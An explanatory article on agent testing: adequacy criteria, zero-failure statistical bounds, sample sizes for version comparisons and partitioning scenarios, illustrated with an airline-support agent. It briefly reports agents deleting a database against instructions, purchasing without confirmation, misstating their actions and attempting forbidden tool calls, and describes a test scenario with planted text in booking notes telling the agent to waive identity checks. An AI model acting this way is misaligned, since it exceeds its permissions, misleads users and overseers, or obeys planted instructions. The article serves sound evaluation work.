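# How many test scenarios it takes to trust an AI agent that takes actions

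## What counts as enough testing for an agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions that search a database, send a message, charge a card or change a record. Besides the model and tools, an agent includes written instructions and code, called the harness or scaffold, that passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats an agent as the model and harness working together. Rewording an instruction or adding a tool therefore makes a different agent, just as changing the model does, and developers can only assume that old test results still apply.

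Teams usually test an agent on invented scenarios before they release it. Software testing researchers have long studied how many tests a program needs, and which ones. They developed several ways to judge whether a set of tests is good enough, but mostly for programs that always return the same output for the same input, which agents don't always do.

### What a test of an agent judges

Agents do most of their damage through actions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and how OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Agents' own reports of their actions are also unreliable. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.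 *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, counted 679 reports (10.3%) in which the agent misstated what it had done. In one, the agent claimed to have updated 15 files but had left one untouched. Because the study covers only reported failures, the percentage doesn't measure how often agents in general misstate their actions.

Checking only the records can miss a false message to the customer. An agent that rightly declines a refund but tells the customer the money is on its way would still pass, because the database is correct. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) presents 507 business-workflow cases, all of which check the final state of the backend (the databases and services behind the agent). Only 30 also check the agent's closing message. The other 477 don't, on the reasoning that the records fully capture the required outcome, which will often be true.

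A test may also need to check the route the agent took. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that many failures are visible only in the trajectory, the recorded sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and results. For example, an agent that issues a refund without checking identity, but happens to be talking to the right person, ends in the same state as one that did the check. Anthropic warns against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, since agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designer did not foresee. A test can address both concerns by forbidding a refund before the identity check and leaving the rest of the route open.

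Quizzing the agent about its policy is not a substitute for running it. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) examined ten model-harness pairings and found that agents that assessed actions well on paper carried them out less well in interactive use, often because they investigated too little or acted too soon.

### Scenarios, runs, suites and graders

A *scenario* is one test situation: a starting state, a request, and a rule for what counts as acceptable behaviour. A *run* is one attempt by the agent at one scenario. Because a model's output varies, the same scenario can pass on one run and fail on the next, and testers often run it many times. The *suite* is the set of scenarios they use to judge the agent, and the *grader* is the code, model or person that decides whether a run was acceptable. (Anthropic's guide writes "task" for scenario and "trial" for run.)

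Writing the rule is the hard part. Anthropic considers a rule good if two experts in the domain would independently reach the same verdict. Even a rule that looks clear may not account for unexpected behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, failed a flight-booking problem in τ²-bench, a public collection of simulated customer-service tasks, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Anthropic regards this as a creative solution, but an airline might consider it exactly the kind of behaviour the test was meant to catch.

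Consider an airline-support agent that can look up, rebook, cancel and refund bookings. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes an existing test suite for such agents, the airline part of τ²-bench. It has 50 tasks, each with a written policy, a set of tools and a customer played by another language model. To pass, the agent must leave the backend in the target state and meet the task's communication requirements. Suppose the tester of our example agent has picked out six *factors*, which are conditions that vary between scenarios, each with a short list of possible values.

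| Factor | Values | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Request type | look up, rebook, cancel, refund, out of scope | What the caller wants |
| Caller's authority | owner, delegate, stranger | The caller's right to act on this booking |
| Policy verdict | allowed, forbidden, needs approval | What the airline's rules say about the request |
| Tool response | normal, error, malformed | What the booking system returns |
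| Caller pressure | none, insistent | Whether the caller keeps pushing after a refusal |
| Stray instruction in retrieved text | absent, present | Whether a record the agent reads contains text posing as a command |

One scenario might involve a stranger who insists on cancelling someone else's booking, which the policy forbids. The starting state is a database containing that booking, the booking system works normally, and no stray instructions appear. The agent behaves acceptably if it leaves the booking in place, issues no refund, and neither reveals the passenger's details nor promises a cancellation in its reply. Adding a line to the booking's notes field that tells whoever reads it to waive identity checks creates a different scenario. The acceptable behaviour stays the same, but an agent could easily pass one scenario and fail the other.

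The six factors are the tester's guess at what matters. The list doesn't include the caller's language or the length of the conversation, so a test suite built from it would vary them only by accident.

### Adequacy criteria

An *adequacy criterion*, as Weyuker (1986) defined it in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, is a rule for deciding whether testing may stop. A simple one for an agent is that the tests use every tool at least once. Weyuker quoted the testing author Glenford Myers on the two rules that practitioners actually followed, which were to stop when the scheduled time ran out or when all the tests passed. Myers called both meaningless. The second is flawed because a handful of easy tests will satisfy it at once.

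Most agent testing is still at that stage. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Of these teams, 75% had no curated set of tasks with expected results and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which show different versions to different users. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies, of which 25.9% had no explicit evaluation criteria and 70.4% left testing to developers as a side task. Huo and colleagues conclude that there is no widely accepted standard for how much agent testing is adequate and that teams decide project by project.

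The idea of a principled standard goes back to *Toward a theory of test data selection* (Goodenough and Gerhart, 1975), which set the highest standard possible. It defines a test set as adequate if passing it implies that the program is correct. Any criterion for choosing such sets must be *reliable*, meaning that a program that passes one test set satisfying the criterion passes all of them. It must also be *valid*, meaning that for every error in the program, some test set satisfying the criterion reveals it. Together, these properties guarantee that a program that passes one such set is correct. If it still contained an error, then by validity it would fail some other such set, which reliability rules out.

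It is hard to know that a criterion has both properties without already knowing where the errors are. Howden (1976) proved in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy* that no mechanical procedure can produce, for every program, a test set certain to expose an error if there is one. Trying every possible input would work for a program with few possible inputs, but an agent that accepts free text has too many to try. The argument also assumes that an input that succeeded once will succeed again, which does not hold for agents.

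Researchers then turned to approximations that a tester can measure, according to *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May. *Statement coverage* is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute, and *branch coverage* is the share of its decision points where they follow every branch. The *mutation score* is the share of detectable planted faults that the tests catch. The survey defines a criterion as a function C(p, s, t) of a program p, a specification s and a test set t. The function gives either true or false, which serves as a stopping rule, or a number from 0 to 1, which serves as a measurement. Any threshold on that number also gives a stopping rule.

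The adequacy of a test set does not depend on whether the program passes it, and Weyuker gave an argument for keeping the two separate. Suppose a test set is adequate only if the program passes all of it, and that adding tests never makes an adequate set inadequate. Take a program with an error and an adequate test set for it, then add an input that triggers the error. The larger set must still be adequate, yet the program fails it. Under these two assumptions, therefore, nobody could adequately test an incorrect program. For an agent, the adequacy of the test suite and the pass rate on it are separate facts, and a reader needs both.

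Branch and path coverage are imperfect proxies for how much of a program's behaviour has been tested. *Assessing and generating test sets in terms of behavioural adequacy* (Fraser and Walkinshaw, 2015) gives the example of a small program that sorts people by body mass index. A test set that takes every branch and every path through the code still misses a bug that labels some people of normal weight overweight, because no test falls in the affected range. Fraser and Walkinshaw point out that covering 75% of the branches could mean exploring 15% of the program's behaviour, or 5%.

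The gap is even wider for agents, because the model's response to its input determines whether the agent refunds a stranger, and no branch in the harness contains that decision. Code coverage is still useful for the harness, which can have ordinary bugs, and *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) applies coverage and mutation scores to the harness code of widely used open-source agents. But existing tests already focus mostly on the conventional parts. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that less than 5% of testing effort went to the model-driven planning component and about 1% of tests involved the prompts. An adequacy criterion for an agent's behaviour has to refer to situations and actions instead of code. It might require that, for any two factors, every combination of their values appears in at least one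 scenario, which testers arrange with a compact table called a covering array. Or it might require the suite to expose a set of mutants, which are copies of the agent with one deliberate fault each.

### Three meanings of "enough"

Whether a test suite is enough depends on what it is for. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes debug testing, which looks for defects so that developers can remove them, from operational testing, which runs software on the mix of inputs expected in use to assess its reliability. Teams that maintain an agent also test to learn whether a new version is worse than the old one.

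A test suite meant to find faults should consist of difficult scenarios, such as unknown callers, malformed responses, and requests that need approval the caller does not have. It succeeds when it exposes faults nobody knew about, and it is large enough when further kinds of difficulty would be repetition. Its pass rate is a poor measure of everyday performance, because an airline agent that handles 60% of these scenarios might or might not handle nearly all of an ordinary day's callers. Frankl and colleagues also warn that the technique that finds the most failures may not deliver the most reliable program. For example, if ten faults each spoil one conversation in a million and an eleventh spoils one in a hundred, fixing only the first ten barely changes what customers experience.

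**Telling whether a new version is worse.** Both versions must face the same scenarios, but the mix need not resemble real traffic, because only the difference between their results matters. Anthropic calls suites of this sort regression evals and advises that their pass rate should be near 100%, so that a drop signals breakage. Upgrades can break an agent's workflow, and one team that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept older models running beside newer ones for that reason. In the *AlphaEval* survey, 63% of companies had low confidence that model updates improved their products. Anthropic's often-repeated advice is to start with 20–50 tasks, because changes early in development have large effects, which small samples can detect. That reasoning supports using a small suite to check whether a recent change broke something, but not to estimate how often the agent will fail once customers have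 it.

To bound how often an agent will fail in use, a team needs scenarios drawn at random from the *usage distribution*, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. If most callers want to look something up, most of the scenarios should be look-ups. The failure rate in testing estimates the failure rate in use only if the scenarios are drawn this way. Even if the agent never fails in testing, the team can only put an upper limit on that rate, and the limit depends on the number of runs. A single rate also counts a clumsy sentence the same as a wrongful refund. Frankl and colleagues leave the consequences of failure out of their analysis but note that it could be applied separately to failures of a given severity. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe.

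Weyuker objected to judging test adequacy by expected use. Her example was a text formatter that its makers intend only for secretaries writing letters. If they test lightly the features that secretaries never touch, programmers who later adopt the formatter may depend on those features. She observed that features nobody was expected to use tend to get used. Frankl and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that hunting for failures that almost never occur wastes effort that could have gone into common ones. For an agent open to the public, Weyuker's objection is especially strong when the action is dangerous. Insistent strangers may be a tiny fraction of an airline's callers today, but if insistence turns out to produce refunds, that fraction will soon grow, and a usage distribution measured before release cannot show the change.

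Adequacy criteria mainly determine which scenarios go into a suite, while statistics determine how many runs a numerical claim needs, so neither can replace the other. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the exact relationship between any particular criterion and the reliability of software that satisfies it is still unclear, so full coverage of the six factors would not by itself justify saying that the airline agent fails less than once in a thousand calls. Ten thousand successful runs of simple look-ups would support a tight bound on the failure rate for simple look-ups, but they would not show what the agent does when the booking system returns a malformed record halfway through a refund.

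## How many scenarios a stated failure rate requires

Suppose the airline wants to tell its customers that the agent mishandles fewer than one call in a hundred. Before testing, it has to decide what counts as mishandling and how much risk of being wrong it will accept. A short calculation then gives the smallest number of runs that could support the claim. The calculation is valid only if the scenarios resemble the calls the agent will get, and most test suites don't meet that condition.

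### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the agent's true failure rate, meaning the share of calls it would get wrong over a very long period of use. If a tester draws n calls at random and runs the agent once on each, the chance that any one call goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails on 5% of calls gets through ten of them without a failure about 60% of the time, so ten clean runs prove very little. It gets through 59 less than 5% of the time. Testers conventionally accept a 5% risk of being fooled, so they look for the smallest n that satisfies

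(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, or equivalently n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

| Claim | Runs needed with no failures | Shortcut (3/p) | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on fewer than 5% of calls | 59 | 60 | 93 |
| Fails on fewer than 1% of calls | 299 | 300 | 473 |
| Fails on fewer than 0.1% of calls | 2,995 | 3,000 | 4,742 |

This shortcut is called the rule of three. It works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. It also works in reverse, so n clean runs put an upper limit of roughly 3/n on the failure rate. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the rule to safety tests that give a model harmful requests. If none of 520 prompts produces a harmful output, the upper limit is 0.57%. A perfect score on the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench would give an upper limit of 5.8%, even if those tasks were a random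 sample of real calls.

The 5% means that an agent with a failure rate of 1% or higher would pass a 299-run test at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that an agent that passes has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 1%. That chance also depends on how likely the agent was to be that reliable before the test.

Reporting the limit is more honest than reporting "no failures". *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which tests a procedure for evaluating AI systems, found no false positives among 20 components. It therefore reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-positive rate, which is within the 20% tolerance set in advance. It also states that this limit guarantees nothing about classes of component outside the sample.

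If one of the 299 runs fails, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%, and the tester would have needed 473 runs with only that one failure to support the original claim. A tester who would have stopped at 299 after a clean result, but adds 174 runs after one failure, gives a bad agent two chances to pass. An agent that fails on exactly 1% of calls would pass this two-stage test about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The tester should therefore choose the number of runs and the number of failures allowed before starting.

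The team will probably fix whatever caused the failure, and then the count has to start again. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a repair may introduce a new fault worse than the old one. In their view, testing can give confidence in the repair only if the repaired program runs for a long time without a failure.

The figures in the table are also minimum test sizes, and a good agent may well fail these tests. An agent that gets 0.5% of calls wrong, half the rate the airline's claim allows, has a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. Even at 0.1%, the chance is only 74%. To give a good agent a fair chance of passing, a team needs a larger test that allows a few failures.

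### Where the scenarios have to come from

The bound still applies if the agent responds differently to the same call on different runs, because p averages over both the random draw of calls and the variation in the agent's behavior. But it requires the tester to draw the calls independently from the usage distribution. Running the agent five times on each of 60 scenarios doesn't give 300 independent draws, because each scenario is repeated five times.

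People who hand-pick a test suite don't draw scenarios at random. They include a scenario because it seems important or recently went wrong, so nobody can say how likely a real caller is to produce it. Kaur gives the extreme case, in which an agent could fail only in situations that hardly ever appear in the tests but make up nearly all of its real use. It would pass the tests and fail almost everyone. A clean result therefore puts no upper limit on the failure rate in real use without some assumption connecting the tests to that use.

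Kaur also compared two widely used collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure based on word frequencies, prompts from the collections had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. The difference is unsurprising because the collections are meant to imitate attackers, and Kaur notes that the comparison does not measure how closely they resemble real attacks. But it means that pass rates on these collections do not estimate how often ordinary users receive a harmful answer.

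Hand-written scenarios are often variations on a few themes, so they are not independent either. Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of scenarios per theme and ρ is the correlation between results within a theme. With 300 scenarios in 30 themes of ten, a correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 1.9. The 300 scenarios then provide about as much information as 158 independent ones, and a clean result puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1.9% instead of 1%. Kaur warns that substituting this smaller number is only a first approximation, but clustering always makes a clean result weaker evidence than it would be from the same number of independent scenarios.

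If the tester knows how often each type of request occurs, weighting the results can correct part of the problem. Suppose the suite contains 60 scenarios of each of the five request types, with these results:

| Request type | Share of real calls | Failures in 60 runs | Contribution to weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Rebook | 15% | 3 | 0.75% |
| Cancel | 8% | 3 | 0.40% |
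| Refund | 5% | 9 | 0.75% |
| Out of scope | 2% | 6 | 0.20% |

The raw failure rate is 21 out of 300, or 7%. Multiplying each type's failure rate by its share of real calls gives 2.1%, which is a much better estimate of what callers will experience. But this estimate depends heavily on just 60 look-ups. None of them failed, but that result is consistent with a look-up failure rate of up to 4.9%, which would add 3.4 percentage points to the overall rate. A tester who wants a precise overall estimate should use most of the runs for look-ups, even though all the failures were in other types of call.

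Weighting corrects the proportions of request types but not the choice of scenarios within each type. If the 60 refund scenarios are all harder than real refund requests, the measured failure rate for refunds will be too high whatever its weight. Weighting also can't account for situations missing from the suite, such as a caller who switches languages halfway through. The share of each request type can also change after release, as Weyuker's objection to judging tests by expected use implies.

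The alternative is to sample real requests. An airline with recorded calls to its human staff could draw several hundred at random and turn each into a scenario with a matching database. Littlewood and Strigini report that developers have done representative testing in realistic industrial conditions, and that later operation confirmed the predictions. They also warn that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and they knew of no way to use a figure measured in one environment to predict reliability in another. Callers may talk to a machine differently than they do to staff, so requests sampled from a limited release of the agent would be better still.

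### Comparing two versions

To show that a new version is better or worse than the old one, the tester has to allow for chance in both sets of results. The usual formula for the number of scenarios per version is

n = [a√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + b√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates and p̄ is their average. The constant a sets the risk of a false alarm. For a 5% risk, it is 1.96 in a two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction, and 1.645 in a one-sided test, which looks in only one. The constant b sets the *power*, the chance of detecting the change if it is real. It is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%.

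Suppose a developer hopes that rewriting the instructions has raised the pass rate from 50% to 90%. The average is 70%, so the first term is 1.96 × √0.42, or 1.27, and the second is 0.84 × √0.34, or 0.49. Their sum squared is 3.10, and dividing by 0.4² gives 19.4, so about 20 scenarios per version are enough, though the formula is only a rough approximation at this size. With the same settings, about 50 scenarios per version are enough to detect a rise from 50% to 77%. Calculations like these are the reason for the common advice to start with 20 to 50 tasks.

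Smaller changes take far more scenarios to detect, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference. For a 90% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, with a one-sided 5% risk of a false alarm, the tester needs about 217 scenarios per version. If the old pass rate is known precisely, the tester only has to measure the new version, and about 100 runs are enough. Teams often treat last month's score as known precisely, but if it came from 50 runs, it could easily be several points off, and 100 runs would be too few.

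Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, also says it takes about 100 runs to detect a ten-point drop in the pass rate, but for each scenario separately. A suite of 50 scenarios therefore needs 5,000 runs per check. At $5 to $15 for a complex run on a leading model, Bhardwaj estimates the cost at $25,000 to $75,000. A team that only wants to know whether the overall pass rate has fallen can run each version once on 217 scenarios, though it may miss a scenario that now fails every time.

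Running both versions on the same scenarios can reduce the number further, because only the scenarios where their results differ help show which is better. Suppose that in 12% of all scenarios the old version passes and the new one fails, and in 2% the new version passes and the old one fails. The pass rate has still fallen by ten points, but about 117 shared scenarios are now enough. The reduction depends on how often the versions agree, which the tester can only guess beforehand.

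When failures are rare, comparing two versions takes many more prompts than bounding the failure rate of one. Kaur calculates that showing a drop from 1% to 0.5%, with 80% power and a one-sided 5% risk, takes about 3,679 prompts per version, whereas 299 prompts without a failure are enough to bound a single version's failure rate below 1%. A suite large enough to support a release may therefore be far too small to show that the next release has halved the failure rate.

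### What NIST's 2026 guidance recommends

Official guidance on these questions is recent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops voluntary standards, including for AI. In January 2026 NIST invited comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft set of practices for testing language models and agent systems, with a section on analysing and reporting results. In February it published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which distinguishes *benchmark accuracy* (performance on the particular questions in a test) from *generalized accuracy* (performance on the wider population of similar questions).

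Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different margins of error. A common method divides the spread of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST finds that this gives a valid margin for generalized accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the benchmark's questions are fixed and chance in choosing them adds no error. One model can therefore be reliably better on a particular test while it remains uncertain which would do better on similar questions. A team checking whether an update broke any of its 200 regression scenarios can use the narrower margin, but it needs the wider one to draw conclusions about scenarios outside the suite.

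NIST also recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, a standard technique in other fields, which estimate how difficult each question is and how capable each AI model is instead of only averaging scores. In a test on 22 language models and three question-answering benchmarks, the technique gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from averaging, with narrower margins of error, but it required more assumptions about the data. It also separates variation between repeated answers to the same question from variation between questions. The language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, but on one set their answers to the same question were more consistent and their performance varied more between questions. When an agent's results vary between runs of the same scenario, the test needs more runs of each scenario, and when they vary between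 scenarios, it needs more scenarios.

NIST gives no universal formula and leaves the method to the evaluator, who should state which accuracy the test measures and what it assumes. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also recommends calculating statistical power and balancing the number of test items and trials against the budget. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote it for outside evaluators. It does not formally cover agent evaluations, but it says many of its practices apply to them.

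Even generalized accuracy doesn't measure the failure rate in use, because it covers only questions similar to those in the test. If the tester invented the test scenarios, the similar ones are just others the tester might have invented.

### Failures too rare to test for

Some failures are serious enough that one in a thousand is too many. Supporting a claim of fewer than one wrongful refund in a million calls would take about three million runs with no wrongful refunds. At $5 to $15 each, those runs would cost $15 million to $45 million. Bhardwaj's experiments were far cheaper, at $227 for 7,605 runs. At that price, three million runs would cost about $90,000, so a large company may be able to afford to test a one-in-a-million claim for a simple agent.

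*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes a harder version of this problem in aviation, where a flight computer is permitted a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. Such a computer would fail on average once in ten billion hours, so waiting for a single failure would take over a million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000.

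Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around this. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Using data from six programs, they calculated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed to meet the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, because the remaining bugs appear less often as the program improves. The other is to have three separately written versions vote on each action. If each version fails once in a million executions and their failures are independent, the system looks extremely reliable. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together far more often than independence would predict. The same problem could affect an agent whose refunds are checked by a second language model, since both models may misread the same unusual request.

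They allowed one exception, for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. Agents are often closer to this case than flight computers are, since a team can simulate thousands of calls in parallel. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible, and they rejected the reading that their earlier paper had set a fixed numerical limit. The failure rate a team can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing the team can afford. Once testing is cheap, other doubts matter more, such as whether the simulation is faithful and whether the grader is right.

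None of these numbers reflect what the team knew before the test. Bayesian statistics includes that knowledge by starting with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updating it with the results. A tester who initially considers every failure rate equally likely needs 298 clean runs to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%, almost the same as before. If earlier evidence is worth another 200 clean runs, 98 new ones are enough.

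The 200 are hard to justify. If they come from a pilot of the same agent on real calls, counting them is reasonable. If they come from the previous version, with a different model or different instructions, someone has to decide how much weight to give them, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. A good record on earlier products also gives limited support. Starting from ignorance, a team whose last five products all met their target can put the chance that the sixth will meet its target at only six in seven.

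For very rare failures, confidence in a claimed failure rate depends almost entirely on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a system has run for some period without failing and nothing else is known about it, it has a 50% chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. Someone who can test for only a thousand hours but wants to claim a 50% chance of running more than a million hours without failure must essentially have believed the claim already. Kaur's calculations support the same conclusion. Suppose someone thinks that failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% are equally likely. After 520 clean runs, they should still think there is a 44% chance that the rate is 0.1%.

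Testing is therefore the wrong way to establish that some failures almost never happen. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recommend favouring designs that allow better evidence, from proof as well as testing. The airline could have ordinary code refuse any refund until the identity check has succeeded, so that engineers can inspect that code or prove it correct. They would still have to test whether someone can talk the agent into passing the wrong person through the check.

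### Estimating what the tests have not shown

A tester with a random sample of sessions can also estimate how much of the agent's behaviour is missing from the sample. Suppose the tester sorts 200 random sessions into kinds, for example by what the caller wanted, which tools the agent used and how the conversation ended, and six kinds appear exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* is the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of sessions, so the estimated chance that the next session will be of a kind not yet seen is 6/200, or 3%.

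This works because the next session to arrive is in nearly the same position as one picked at random from the 200. The picked session has exactly a 6 in 200 chance of being a kind that doesn't appear among the other 199, since six of the sessions are the only ones of their kind. The only difference is that the next session is compared with 200 sessions instead of 199.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) brought the method to software testing from ecology, where researchers use it to judge how many species a survey has missed. His main example was a fuzzer, a program that feeds another program randomly altered inputs, running on an image-processing library. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths through the code had been taken exactly once, so the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours the chance was about 0.8 in a million.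 The time since the last new path, a more obvious measure, varied by as much as four orders of magnitude and was little use for deciding when to stop.

Böhme's estimate also gives an upper limit on the risk of unseen failures. If no failure has occurred and any failure would count as a new kind, the chance that the next input fails can't exceed the chance that it is of a new kind. He notes that this holds only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. For an agent, it holds only for sessions drawn the same way as the sample. The number of situations that appear once in a hand-picked suite can't be used for this estimate, because the suite's author decided how often each would appear.

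At 200 sessions the estimate is also imprecise. Another sample of the same size might easily have contained three or ten kinds seen once, giving 1.5% or 5%. McAllester and Ortiz proved a much looser bound that holds for every possible distribution of kinds, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates it. At this sample size, the bound puts the true value within 36 percentage points of the estimate with 95% confidence. Narrowing that to 3 points would take more than 28,000 sessions. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to situations that have appeared too few times for anyone to judge how the system handles them, which is often the more useful question for an agent.

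The estimate also depends on how finely the tester divides the sessions into kinds. If any difference in wording counts as a new kind, nearly all of the 200 sessions will be unique and the estimate will be close to 100%. If the tester counts only the five request types, the estimate may be zero, even though the agent has never dealt with a stranger asking for a refund.

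## Dividing an agent's situations into groups

Nobody can test every call an airline-support agent might receive, so each scenario has to stand for many others. Testers usually divide the possible situations into *cells*, groups that they expect the agent to treat alike, and test at least one situation from each. A few hundred scenarios can then stand in for millions of calls, provided the agent does treat the situations in each cell alike. Otherwise, it may handle the tested situation correctly and still fail on another from the same cell.

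### From factors to cells

*The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests* (Ostrand and Balcer, 1988) sets out the standard procedure, which starts from the specification. The tester takes one function of the system and lists the factors that might change its behaviour, including its inputs and the state of its surroundings. In the paper's example, a command searches a file for a given pattern and prints every line containing it. The pattern is an input, and the file's contents are part of the surroundings. The tester then chooses a few values for each factor and adds constraints to exclude impossible combinations. A program generates the remaining combinations, each of which is a cell.

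Most of the six factors already listed for the airline agent are easy to set. For example, the tester can script the caller to be insistent or make the booking system return an error. The policy verdict is harder to set because it depends on the details of the booking. To create an "allowed" refund, the tester has to invent a booking that qualifies for a refund under the airline's rules.

The choice of details matters most near a limit. Suppose the airline gives full refunds within 24 hours of purchase and requires a supervisor's approval above $500. A ticket bought an hour ago and one bought last month would test both outcomes of the 24-hour rule, but an agent that used the wrong time zone could handle both correctly. Testers therefore add *boundary values*, which lie at a limit and just on either side of it. For this airline, they would include refunds requested 23 hours 59 minutes, exactly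 24 hours, and 24 hours 1 minute after purchase, and refunds of $500 and $500.01. Some boundary cases don't involve a number, such as a delegate whose authorisation expired yesterday, or a caller who paid for the ticket but isn't the passenger.

Writing these scenarios often exposes gaps in the policy before the agent runs. If "within 24 hours" doesn't make clear what happens at exactly 24 hours, two experts could disagree about the right outcome, and the airline has to decide. Hamlet and Taylor (1990) criticize testing by groups in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, but they agree that dividing up a specification is useful early in development and especially good at revealing missing logic.

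The six factors allow 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 540 combinations, but many can't happen. A stranger has no rights over the booking, so the verdict on a stranger's request about it is always "forbidden", which removes 96. For an out-of-scope request, such as a hotel recommendation, the agent never opens a booking, so the caller's authority, the tool response and any stray text make no difference. Those 108 combinations shrink to two, one with an insistent caller and one without. When a request is allowed, the caller has no refusal to push against, which removes another 48 and leaves 290 cells.

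Testers can also use constraints to reduce the number of scenarios. If they decide that one scenario with a malformed tool response is enough, the total falls from 290 to 195. This assumes that the agent handles a malformed response the same way whoever is calling and whatever they want, which may well be false. Testing every pair of values from any two factors at least once takes far fewer scenarios than either total and still tests malformed responses with each type of caller.

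Finally, the tester writes at least one scenario for each cell, choosing the names, routes and phrasing. Picking these details at random is better than using the simplest ones every time. If every caller writes one polite, complete sentence, the suite doesn't test how the agent handles other phrasing.

### Cells from the agent's own structure

A suite built from callers and bookings could leave whole parts of the agent untested. Many agents consist of several sub-agents, each with its own instructions and tools, that hand the conversation to one another. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) uses this structure to make a checklist in which each item needs at least one test. Software reads the agent's code and lists every sub-agent a conversation can reach, every tool each sub-agent is allowed to use, every tool it is forbidden to use,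 and every handoff.

One of their examples is an airline customer-service agent that OpenAI publishes with its toolkit for building agents:

| Sub-agent | Permitted tool | Forbidden tools | Hands off to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | none | FAQ search, seat update | FAQ, seat booking |
| FAQ | FAQ search | seat update | triage |
| Seat booking | seat update | FAQ search | triage |

The checklist for this small agent has 13 items: three sub-agents, two permitted uses of a tool, four forbidden ones and four handoffs. Bhardwaj proposes a similar one that also covers decision paths, states, boundaries and the underlying models.

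Reaching an item can be difficult because the tester controls only what the customer writes. Kahani and Bagherzadeh have a language model write a message for each item without naming the tool or sub-agent. If the log doesn't show the intended event, the model revises the message, up to five attempts in all. In one case they wanted an assistant to hand a user over to a Spanish-speaking colleague, but it answered the first three messages itself. The fourth message asked for a reply in Spanish or a connection to someone who could help in Spanish, and the assistant then handed the user over.

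Across ten agents, the messages triggered 45 of 65 permitted tool uses and 31 of 41 handoffs. Many of the misses involved tools more than one handoff away or specialists with overlapping jobs, and the test software could not call some of the supposed tools. A miss is therefore a reason to investigate, since the message may have been weak or the route may not work. These numbers come from a single run of each test with one small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and simulated tools.

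Forbidden calls need their own tests because ordinary requests give the agent no reason to make them. If the FAQ sub-agent answers a thousand baggage questions without changing a seat, that doesn't show whether it is blocked from changing seats. If a developer accidentally removed that restriction, every permitted task would still succeed. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) found that test suites built around completing tasks often miss such faults.

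The tester has to prompt the agent toward a forbidden call, for instance by asking the FAQ sub-agent about seat sizes and then asking it to move the passenger to 14C. Kahani and Bagherzadeh tested all 248 forbidden pairs of sub-agent and tool in their ten agents, and in 23 cases the sub-agent attempted the forbidden call. Six of the ten agents had at least one failure. In one of them, a request for recent viral posts led a social-media sub-agent to try a web search it wasn't allowed to make.

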